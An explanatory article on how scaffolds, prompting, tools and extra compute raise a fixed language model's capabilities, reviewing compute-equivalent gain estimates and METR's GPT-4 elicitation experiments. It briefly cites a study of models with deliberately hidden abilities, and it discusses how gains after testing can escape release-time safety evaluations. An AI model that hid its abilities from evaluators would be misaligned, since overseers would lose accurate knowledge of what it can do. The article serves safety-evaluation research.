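# How much scaffolding and elicitation can add to a fixed AI model

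## What does it mean to get more out of a fixed model?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set during training. Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the first and larger stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and it is then called the base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further so that it follows instructions, uses tools or works through long chains of thought before it answers (called reasoning training). After release, the model's weights usually stop changing.

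After that, people can still get more out of the model by writing better prompts, connecting it to a browser or a terminal, letting it work for longer, or training it a little more on a narrow task. Researchers call such a technique a post-training enhancement if it improves performance after pre-training at small cost, whether or not it changes the weights. They sometimes express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

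### One task, from a bare model to a second attempt

Suppose a Python library contains a function that reads dates, and for some European inputs it swaps the day and the month. Fixing this without breaking anything else is an ordinary software task.

A person using a bare model pastes in the bug report and perhaps the file that seems to contain the fault, and the model returns text that includes a suggested change. The rest of the library is not in the prompt, so the fix may call a helper function that does not exist. The exchange ends without anyone running the code, so one wrong line in the first draft is enough to fail the task.

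The same model can also be run in a loop with access to a terminal. A small program sends it the bug report and an explanation of how to issue commands. Whenever the reply contains a command, the program runs it, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. The model can search the library, reproduce the bug, try a fix, run the tests and read the error messages. It can now find facts missing from the original prompt, and it has a chance to correct its mistakes. The program is called the scaffold (some authors say "harness"). In March 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, described a series of scaffolds it had built. The simplest had little more than a short prompt and two tools, Bash and Python.

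A model with a terminal can, in principle, already make any edit that a file editor allows. With the editor, the same edit takes less text and is less error-prone, because the model can replace two lines without reprinting a 900-line file. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent systems, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) credit SWE-agent, an early coding scaffold, with the first empirical demonstration that redesigning the model's interface to the computer can substantially raise scores without changing the model.

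A scaffold can also manage the model's memory. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and a few long test logs can fill it. The scaffold may summarise old output, discard it, or keep a file of notes for the model to reread. This lets the model finish longer tasks, but it can go wrong. The usual failures listed in METR's (2024) guidelines for testers include summaries so terse that they omit important information and summaries so wordy that the context window fills up anyway.

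Finally, the scaffold can give the model a second attempt by restoring a clean copy of the library, letting it start over, and keeping the better result. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is never lower than the chance that a single attempt does (pass@1), but the user benefits only if something can pick out the good attempt. For the date bug, the library's own tests might do this. Where no such check exists, the scaffold needs a judge. METR's most elaborate scaffold applied the idea to single steps. The model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The rules of the task may also limit retries. METR could not use some published scaffolds as comparisons because they assume that the agent may submit several answers and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks do not allow.

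The weights were identical in all five set-ups.

### What a scaffold contains

Guo and colleagues write an agent as a pair, a model and a harness, and divide the harness into six parts:

- an observation interface, which turns terminal output, screenshots or web pages into something the model can read;
- a context manager, which selects what goes into each prompt and compresses the rest;
- a control loop, which governs steps, retries, stopping and any handover to other agents;
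- an action interface, which turns the model's text into commands, file edits or web requests;
- a store for state, such as notes, plans, checkpoints and generated files;
- a verification and governance layer, which runs tests, limits permissions and undoes bad changes.

The file editor in the example belongs to the action interface, while memory belongs partly to the context manager and partly to the store. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues give a looser list in their essay on how much scaffolds matter. Their list also includes prewritten advice documents for particular kinds of task, and calls to other models.

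A scaffold that sends the hard steps to a second, stronger model may score very well, but part of the improvement comes from the second model. A comparison therefore shows what a fixed model can do only if it keeps the whole set of models constant.

### Three senses of "fixed"

People who talk about getting more from an existing model differ in what they hold constant, and much of their apparent disagreement about the size of the gains disappears once they specify what that is.

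| Sense | What stays the same | What may change | Gains it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed base model | The pre-trained weights, as a starting point | Post-training, and also the scaffold and run-time computation | Better instruction-following, tool use and reasoning through training, plus gains from the scaffold and computation |
| Fixed weights | All the weights of the released model | The scaffold: prompts, tools, memory, control flow | Better information, more reliable actions, recovery from mistakes |
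| Fixed system | The weights and the scaffold | Run-time computation: longer reasoning, larger budgets, more attempts | More thorough work and more chances to succeed, with the same tools |

"Fixed base model" is the loosest of these, since post-training changes the weights. The phrase still makes sense because pre-training is the largest stage, and someone who already has a base model doesn't have to repeat it.

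METR's 2024 experiments show how a tester can separate the three. To isolate post-training, METR ran its simplest scaffold on the base version of GPT-4 and on two successive versions that OpenAI had post-trained. It left out GPT-4 Turbo because that model probably had a different base, so post-training might not have been the only cause of a difference in score. To isolate the scaffold, METR kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and changed the software around it. It allowed every agent 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, intending this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the comparison. METR also calculated success rates at smaller budgets, which addresses the fixed-system question.

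The comparison did not fully separate changes to the model from changes to the scaffold. The base version of GPT-4 got a demonstration of agent behaviour in its prompt that the later versions did not. The judge in the most elaborate scaffold was a fine-tuned copy of the acting model, so what looks like a change of scaffold also included a small amount of further training. Most real comparisons mix the two to some extent.

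It also matters who can make each change. Any customer can write a new scaffold or pay for more attempts. Post-training requires either the weights or a fine-tuning service from the developer. METR had only the service, which offered one type of training. Someone who downloads an open model, or steals a closed one, isn't limited to the training a service offers.

### Elicitation, the elicitation gap and overhang

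Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform a task as well as it can. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists several methods in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. The institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says the methods transfer poorly between models and tasks.

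A tester needs to decide which failures to blame on the set-up. METR's guidelines sort failures into three kinds. Spurious failures have an easy fix that works everywhere, such as when a bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that may do harm on another. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens before it finishes. METR advises testers to fix every spurious failure, make an honest attempt to fix the others on a set of practice tasks, and then count the failures that remain on the real test against the model. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not shown by experiment that the categories are natural ones.

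The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scored in a test and what it could score with better elicitation. Testers can observe only the first of these. If a team reports 40% and a second team later gets 55% from the same model, the first team's gap was at least 15 points, and a third team might show that it was larger. In the evaluation protocol it published with the guidelines, METR (2024) replaced the unobservable maximum with the practical question of whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result.

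Overhang, the wider term, means ability that existing models have but nobody has yet drawn out. A hurried test can leave a large elicitation gap without any overhang if ordinary users already know how to get better results. Whether a large overhang exists now is disputed. One LessWrong post is titled *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, but a commenter in the discussion doubted that companies with commercial coding scaffolds could get massively better scores on a standard coding benchmark even if they tried.

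### Benchmark scores and time horizons

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and its score is usually the share of tasks that a system completes. People attach the score to the model's name, although it depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, makes the strong claim that a statement about capability describes only a testing configuration if it leaves out the elicitation. Five sets of tasks recur in the evidence on elicitation.

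- GAIA, which Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, introduced, has 466 questions with short factual answers that are easy to state but may take many steps of browsing, file reading and calculation. People scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins 15%; two years later *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran 14 models on 165 of the questions under two scaffolds, recorded scores above 60%.
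- SWE-bench consists of real issues from open-source Python projects, which the system must resolve so that the project's tests pass.
- CORE-Bench supplies the code and data behind published papers and asks the system to reproduce the results.
- ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of interactive visual puzzles, played turn by turn. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the player gets no instructions and never learns the objective in advance.
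- METR's task suite consists mainly of self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person needs.

Changing the scaffold can easily change the test. For puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats a run with a different description, or without the images, as a different environment, even though the underlying puzzle is the same. If a scaffold raises the score by explaining the goal to the model, part of the gain comes from the person who wrote the explanation.

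METR uses its task suite to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure at a success rate of 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers first estimate how long each task takes a person, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it. They choose a scaffold for the model on a small practice set and then run the model six times on each test task. Finally, they fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works unattended, and a model with a two-hour horizon often finishes two-hour tasks several times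 faster than a person.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few more attempts could help with the mixed group, but the tasks it always failed probably need something else.

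Time horizons measured on different versions of METR's task suite cannot safely be compared. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR attributed such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. METR revised the suite again in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on that round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

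### Why the size of the limit matters

Developers and governments test models around the time of release and use the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. These decisions assume that the results help predict what the model will be able to do later, when other people use it. The assumption is sound if the most that anyone can add to the model's abilities is small and well known. A careful test at release then covers nearly everything the model will ever be able to do, and a modest safety margin on the score covers the rest.

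If the limit is high or unknown, a model that testers judged safe may become more capable without retraining when someone builds a better scaffold or spends more on each task. This has already happened to some extent. *The Elicitation Game*, a study that tests elicitation techniques on models with deliberately hidden abilities, notes numerous cases in which people drew out latent capabilities, sometimes long after a model's release. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can respond by adding restrictions or withdrawing access, but it can't do so once the weights are public. A rule that requires fresh tests only when a company trains a new model would miss the change.

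The risk depends on the user. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford, so a gain that requires all three may be out of reach for most of them. METR thinks evaluators should test models with enhancements in place, but concedes that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve.

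How much more can people get from the models that already exist, and does anyone know the answer well enough to rely on it? Past gains can show that the limit is at least as high as what people have already achieved. To rule out a large surprise, someone would have to show that the limit is not much higher than that, for a specific task and a specific definition of "fixed".

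## How large are the gains when expressed as training compute?

Suppose a calculator adds ten points to a model's score on a maths test, and a better prompt adds five points on a reading test. The scores alone don't show which change helped more, because a point may be much harder to gain on one test than on the other. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as a common unit. Training compute works as a basis for comparison because models improve at a very wide range of tasks as developers use more of it.

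The survey covers techniques published between 2020 and 2023 and tested on models such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-3.5. Its numbers are therefore dated, but its method, and most of the reasons to be careful with it, apply to any model.

### From a score to a ratio

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model with the same training compute C and the enhancement.
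3. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide one by the other: CEG = C′/C.

The definition assumes that developers train every model compute-optimally, dividing compute between model size and data so that no run with less compute could reach the same performance. It also applies to one benchmark at a time, which matters because extra training tends to help with nearly everything, whereas a tool like a calculator helps with arithmetic.

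Step 3 is the hardest. The ideal method would be to train a series of plain models of increasing size and find the one that just matches p*. Davidson and colleagues instead relied on the papers that introduced each technique, which usually tested only a few model sizes, and ran no experiments themselves. They looked for cases where a small model with the enhancement beat a larger model without it. If the larger model took 20 times the compute and still lost, a plain model would need more than 20 times the compute to match the enhanced one. The ratio of their training compute is therefore a lower bound on the CEG, which is why most figures in the survey are given as "above" some number. Where the small model fell only slightly short, they used the ratio as a rough point estimate. Where a paper reported three or more sizes, they could also fit a curve to the plain models' results and read C′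 from it.

Toolformer shows how this works. It is a language model with about 6 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Training the underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps in which people count compute). GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, took about 3.1 × 10²³. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, Toolformer did better than GPT-3, so

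CEG > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.

On question answering, Toolformer was compared with OPT, a larger model trained with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is above 7. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant gain, even though it could call a translator. The technique's CEG therefore ranges from 1 to more than 20, depending on the task. The fine-tuning used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of the original training compute.

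The Toolformer comparison is also imprecise because GPT-3 and the model underlying Toolformer differ in design and training data as well as in compute. Part of the difference in score may therefore have nothing to do with tools. Davidson and colleagues list this as one of two estimates that mix model families.

### The estimates

The survey sorts enhancements into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (generating several answers and picking one) and data (producing better material for fine-tuning).

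| Category | Technique | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Run-time cost, as a multiple of the plain model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates; no gain on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Few-shot prompting | Above 26 on SuperGLUE; about 2 on two other benchmarks | None | Between 5 and 50 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | About 10 |
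| Scaffolding | LATS agent | Above 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
| Solution choice | Verification | Above 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | About 200 |
| Data, with solution choice | Data cleaning and majority voting | Above 2,000 on two maths benchmarks; above 6 on two broader science benchmarks | About 10% | Above 64 in maths |

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples into the prompt. SuperGLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions, tries them out, and has the model reflect on its failures. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. In verification, a fine-tuned copy of the model rates 100 candidate solutions and submits the one it rates highest. The last row describes Minerva,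 a version of PaLM that its developers trained further on scientific papers, which they cleaned up in a way that preserved the formulas. Minerva answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that took part in the survey, summarises the typical gain as equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. The one-time cost was below 10% of the pre-training cost in the cases where the survey estimated it, and often below 0.1%.

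The CEG ignores run-time cost, so it should be read alongside the last column. A 200-fold increase matters little to someone who wants to show once that a model can do a dangerous task, because the bill is very small to begin with, but it matters a great deal to a company that answers millions of questions a day. The costs are rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues got 80 for LATS by multiplying eight levels of search by five options at each level and two model calls per option. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, later put it at about 168 and report that the creators of LATS confirmed the figure.

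The numbers in the table are ratios between model sizes. The 26 for few-shot prompting and for verification is the ratio between two sizes of GPT-3. The 9 for chain of thought is the ratio between PaLM with 540 billion weights and PaLM with 62 billion. The survey's 67 for data cleaning alone is 540 billion divided by 8 billion. Two techniques that share a CEG of "above 26" may still differ in usefulness, because each lifted a small GPT-3 past the largest one, and the family had no larger model to compare them with.

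### Where the unit misleads

A CEG depends on two things: how much the enhancement helps, and how much extra training would have helped instead. If a model's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute, the relation is simple:

CEG = 10^(g/s),

where g is the gain from the enhancement in points and s is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute would buy.

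Suppose a scaffold adds 8 points on each of three benchmarks. On the first, a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, so the scaffold is equivalent to 10^(8/10), or 6.3, times the compute. On the second, a tenfold increase adds 25 points, so the same 8 points are equivalent to only 2.1 times the compute. On the third, a tenfold increase adds just 2 points, so they are equivalent to 10,000 times the compute. A very high CEG may therefore mean that an enhancement is powerful, or that extra training compute raises scores on that benchmark only slowly, and readers can't tell which from the CEG alone.

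The Minerva figures look like a case of this. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the plain PaLM models and estimated that data cleaning had a CEG of 1,700 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 5 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Adding majority voting raised the figures to 1.2 million on MATH and 6 on GSM8K. They call some of these values implausibly high and suspect that the straight line is wrong. The "above 2,000" in the table has the same origin. The largest plain PaLM had only 67 times the compute of the smallest, so any ratio above 67 depends on extending the line beyond the PaLM models that existed.

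#### An estimate from two points

The largest CEG for a scaffold in the survey is about 400, for LATS on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. LATS scored 71, which was 39 points more than ReAct, a simpler scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions. To convert these points into compute, Davidson and colleagues took scores for plain GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from another paper. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher, and they estimated that it had taken ten times the training compute. At that rate, a 39-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400.

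A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so we can't tell from these data whether a line is the right shape. The calculation then extends the line to more than twice the distance between the points. The training compute figures for both models were also outside estimates. If GPT-4 had used five times the compute of GPT-3.5, the same scores would give a CEG of about 66, and if it had used 20 times, about 2,400. The estimate is probably too unreliable to use for anything. Davidson and colleagues describe it as very uncertain and left it out of their summary table.

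The figure of above 10 on HumanEval is better supported, because it rests on a direct comparison in which GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. But the result depends on which GPT-4 score one uses. Lifland and colleagues collected four published scores for plain GPT-4 on HumanEval: 67, 80, 82 and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, clearly above the first three but just below the fourth. Using the fourth score would change the CEG only slightly, from above 10 to about 10, but the 20-point spread among baselines is larger than many of the gains that people attribute to scaffolds.

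#### Chain of thought, measured again

PaLM's developers trained every size of the model on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. With enough text, the largest model would have scored higher, so comparing the sizes understates the value of extra training compute and overstates the compute-equivalent gain from chain of thought.

Davidson and colleagues checked this in an appendix, using data that Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic had published on newer models. They compared models with 52 billion and 175 billion weights on eight benchmarks. On seven of them, the CEG of chain of thought was between 1.2 and 2, far below the earlier figure of 9. Some of the drop reflects the choice of tasks, because chain of thought helps most with maths and symbol manipulation, and most of the eight benchmarks involve little of either.

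Of the eight benchmarks, chain of thought helped most on the remaining one, AQuA, where it raised the larger model's score by more than ten points. Yet the CEG was 0.05, which would normally mean that chain of thought did as much harm as a 95% cut in training compute. The figure is meaningless here because, without chain of thought, the 175-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 52-billion-parameter one, so the fitted line sloped downwards.

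Both estimates appear in the same paper, but the summary table includes only the higher one. For ordinary tasks, 1.5 is a better single figure than 9.

#### Gains that change with scale

The gain from an enhancement may also depend on the model's size. Chain of thought usually helped larger PaLM models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues mention that OpenAI had said GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did. Davidson and colleagues therefore report each CEG only for the scale at which it was measured.

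*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) builds this dependence into the definition. It replaces the single CEG with a function f(C), such that a new training method with compute C/f(C) matches an old method with compute C. A multiplier is then meaningful only for a given C. The paper applies this to pre-training methods, not scaffolds, but the effect can be large. Epoch AI's newsletter, Gradient Updates, cites the paper's comparison of a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older neural network design. Switching to the transformer was worth 6.3 times the compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If scaffolds behave similarly, a CEG measured on GPT-3.5 in 2023 is little evidence of what the same scaffold would add to a current model.

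#### When there is no C′

Many scaffolds let a model do things it otherwise couldn't do at all. A model without a terminal can't run code, however much compute went into training it, and a model without a browser can't look up today's news. In such cases no C′ exists, so there is no CEG. The survey describes one agent that planned and carried out chemical syntheses through laboratory robots, and another that learned to play Minecraft by writing and storing its own small programs. It gives no CEG for either. Tree of Thoughts and Parsel could be compared with bare models, but their papers had too few data points to estimate a CEG.

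LATS is therefore the only scaffold in the survey with any CEG. Most of what a present-day coding scaffold does, such as running tests and editing files, can't be measured in CEG. To get around this, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing an agent that has a basic scaffold with one that has a better scaffold, but little data of that kind existed in 2023.

#### Which results get published

Researchers who invent a technique also choose the benchmarks used to demonstrate it. They are more likely to publish a comparison with a bigger model when their method wins, and a CEG can't be calculated without one. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their procedure adds a third by keeping the highest ratio among the valid pairs on each benchmark unless there is a specific reason to reject it.

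"Above 26" is a cautious estimate for one benchmark, which may be unusually favourable, so the gain on a typical task may be well below 26. Lifland and colleagues tried to correct for this by guessing each enhancement's gain on an average task. They cut chain of thought to about 3 and verification to about 20. They reduced WebGPT, a GPT-3 model with a web browser, from about 20 on question answering to 8 overall. They call these adjustments ad hoc and admit that the "average task" is not well defined.

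### Do the gains multiply?

A person with a downloaded or stolen model would combine several enhancements. If a prompt and a verifier each improve performance as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute, using both might match a 100-fold increase, or only a 10-fold increase if they fix the same mistakes. With a dozen techniques available, these two assumptions lead to vastly different estimates.

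Davidson and colleagues left open whether the gains from different enhancements multiply when combined. They suspect diminishing returns, partly because full multiplication would soon produce absurdly large numbers, but they found few studies that tested the same enhancements both separately and together. The highest CEGs in their survey come from combinations. For InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, they calculated a CEG above 3,900 by multiplying a gain of 30 from learning from human demonstrations by a gain of 130 from reinforcement learning on human preferences. The figure therefore assumes that gains multiply and can't be evidence that they do. It also measures the gain by human raters' preferences, which the reinforcement learning had optimised, and InstructGPT showed no gain on many standard language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues say they have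 little confidence in conclusions from their combined figures.

The survey's one small cumulative comparison comes from AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming. AlphaCode's developers added six improvements, one after another, to a model with a billion parameters and recorded the share of problems it solved after each addition.

| Improvements so far | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
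| One | 6.6% |
| Two | 7.7% |
| Three | 6.8% |
| Four | 10.6% |
| Five | 12.4% |
| Six | 12.2% |

Three of the six additions slightly lowered the score, and two others produced nearly all of the gain. Some of the small changes may be noise, and the measured effect of each addition might have differed in another order. With all six, a model of 300 million weights solved 7.5% of the problems, more than the plain billion-weight model, which had taken about six times the training compute. The combined CEG was therefore about 6, far less than the product of the individual gains would be if each addition had been worth around the typical 5 on its own.

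#### A forecast that had to guess

In March 2024 Lifland and colleagues went further and tried to estimate the total gain in capability that an open or leaked model would see as people kept inventing enhancements for it. They worked with SaferAI, which assesses the risks of AI models. They present the estimate as preparation for experiments and warn that it contains a good deal of guesswork.

Within each of the five categories, they gave every new technique an exponent between 0 and 1 for how well it combines with the earlier ones. Toolformer, for example, has a CEG of 7 on their average task, but they gave it an exponent of 0.3 because it overlaps with earlier tools, which have a combined CEG of 9. The new total for tools is 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16.

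To combine the categories, they sorted the five totals from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and used this formula:

Total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴), with M = 0.6.

The largest category counts in full and each later one counts for less. At M = 1 all the gains would multiply, and at M = 0 only the largest would count. The paper describes its choice of M = 0.6 as "arbitrary".

The final totals in their table, which runs to October 2023, are 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a total of about 45,000, whereas multiplying them all together would give about 860 million. Lifland and colleagues regard values of M from 0.3 to 0.8 as defensible, and across that range the total runs from about 1,200 to about 2.4 million. There is also a problem with the inputs, because the total for data jumps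 from 30 to 134 at a technique whose exponent is zero. That technique should have added nothing, and the table includes no explanation for the jump.

Their headline result is that the total rose by about one order of magnitude a year, or by 0.6 to 1.6 orders (4-fold to 40-fold) for other values of M. They ask readers not to take the number too seriously, and it has several limitations. Run-time spending grew over the period, so some of the growth comes from more computation rather than better techniques. Both LATS and verification exceed the limit they had set of about 100 times the plain model's run-time cost. The data also came from different models in different years, although the purpose was to learn what happens to one model over time. They expect returns to diminish on a single model.

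As an example of such a limit, they point out that no enhancement is likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. This would cap GPT-2's CEG on that task at less than 10,000. The example also casts doubt on the total of 45,000. If that total held for an average task, a few years of prompts, tools and fine-tuning would have improved performance by more than the entire increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

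One set of estimates suggested that gains combine more strongly. On HotpotQA, Lifland and colleagues put the gain from ReAct at about 4 times and the gain from LATS at about 400 times. Multiplying them would give 1,600, but they estimated about 1,850 for the two together. This surprised them because they had thought that LATS replaced ReAct, and they added the caveat "if we are interpreting correctly". The caveat seems justified. In the 2023 survey, the 39 points behind the 400 are the difference between LATS and ReAct, but the forecast treats them as the gain from LATS alone. All these figures also rest on a line drawn through only two points, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence.

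Others have assumed that gains accumulate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency threefold each year, and applies this on top of growth in training compute and progress in training methods. Over three years, that rate would give a 27-fold gain, compared with 1,000-fold at the central rate in the 2024 forecast. Neither rate comes from an experiment that held a model fixed and added enhancements one at a time.

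### No recent figure for a scaffold

Lifland and colleagues had concluded by the end of their project that CEG "has serious flaws". They thought it had some value for small, local changes, but recommended that future work focus on raw performance. Research on scaffolds has largely done so. There appears to be no published CEG for a scaffold from 2025 or 2026, although researchers have used CEG for training methods, including reasoning training.

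The survey of agent systems by Guo and colleagues has most of the data needed to convert a gain from scaffolding into training compute, but it lacks the training compute of the models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores on coding tasks ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points. With the scaffold held constant, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, or 24.2 points. If the newer model had taken ten times as much compute to train, the spread between scaffolds would be worth about 6.7 times the compute. If it had taken three times as much, the spread would be worth about 2.5 times. Even with the actual compute figures, the estimate would be doubtful, because a new generation of models usually has better data and post-training as well as more compute. Epoch AI has a similar problem in measuring software progress as a whole.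 It finds that existing estimates don't fully capture improvements in post-training, and that developers publish too little about post-training compute to work out a trend.

Gundlach and colleagues restate the 2023 result for LATS as "approximately" ten times the compute, although the original gave a lower bound. They then measure the gains from newer scaffolds in money. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. Because the price of a given level of performance falls roughly tenfold a year, they equate such a switch with about two years of progress.

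A price is much easier to observe than training compute, but converting a gain into a price has familiar weaknesses. The result depends on the general scaffold used as the baseline, and Gundlach and colleagues say that a baseline without tools would have made many of their scaffolds look far better. Both systems must also reach the same score. METR (2026) points out that the spending needed for a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score. If a bare model can never pass a test, neither the price of passing it nor C′ exists.

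The nearest recent substitute for a training-compute estimate measures a scaffold's gain in model size. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion weights, on competition maths problems. Their scaffold arranges the model's attempts in a tree. The lowest level proposes solutions independently, and each higher level combines the ones below it. With 85 calls per problem, the system scored 43.6%. They then fine-tuned the same model on transcripts of the scaffold at work to see whether it could do as well in a single pass, but it levelled off near 36%. Giving the fine-tuning more adjustable weights added only 2.2 points, while starting from a model with 4 billion weights closed the gap.

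On these problems, 85 calls to a small model did about as well as one pass through a model 2.4 times its size that had been trained on the scaffold's transcripts. This ratio compares numbers of weights rather than training compute, so it is not a CEG, and the two models may also differ in their other training data. Because of the training on transcripts, some of what the scaffold contributed was already in the larger model's weights. A model without that training would probably have to be bigger still to match the scaffold, but Gai and colleagues did not measure how much bigger.

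## How much comes from further training and how much from the scaffold?

Developers usually improve a model and the software around it at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced a gain. A March 2024 experiment by METR separated the two effects better than most, by testing a raw base model, its post-trained versions and a series of scaffolds on the same tasks. The models are long out of date, so the results are only of historical interest.

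### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. They included questions from GAIA, graduate-level science questions, rough numerical estimates, programming puzzles, broken servers to repair and a small web game to copy. Question answering and reasoning accounted for 61% of the weight in the final score, and coding and computer systems for 36%. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents.

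It built four increasingly complex scaffolds. "Basic" read the model's commands from plain text. "Chat" used OpenAI's message format and built-in tool calling. "All tools" added file editing, browsing, vision and aids to structured reasoning, with a revised prompt. "All tools + RM" added a reward model, METR's name for the trained judge that chooses among proposed actions.

In the basic scaffold, the base version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks (±2 points) and the June 2023 version completed 30% (±6). METR puts the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 points, presumably calculated from unrounded figures. Moving the June version to the most elaborate scaffold raised its success rate to 38% (±6), a gain of 8 points that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

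The margins are 95% intervals. If the errors were independent, the gain from the scaffold would be between about 0 and 16 points, and the gain from post-training between about 20 and 32. This calculation is rough because all the agents attempted the same tasks, but it suggests that training contributed more even if the scaffold's true effect was near the top of its range.

The 8 points also depend on METR's choice of baseline. An August 2023 release of AutoGPT and an implementation of ReAct, both open-source agents, did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. If METR had used either one as its baseline, its improvements would have looked larger.

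A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the small gain. The agents with a reward model used about twice as many tokens per step, because the reward model had to read everything too, but success rates had levelled off within the budget of 500,000 tokens per task. This plateau applies only to running these agents for longer, not to other ways of using the same tokens, such as making several complete attempts at the task.

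METR gave reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks of a difficulty that would show differences between these agents, and it kept some task families only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had some success on them. Both choices could inflate every gain in the experiment. The gain from post-training might also be too high because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. With more work, the 5% would probably have been higher.

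There are also reasons to think the estimates are too low. OpenAI had probably optimised GPT-4 for ordinary tasks like these, so easy improvements might remain on dangerous ones. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, and it did not use some obvious techniques, such as training the acting model on human demonstrations. It also developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. This may have exaggerated the gap between the two models and made the gains from elicitation look small by comparison.

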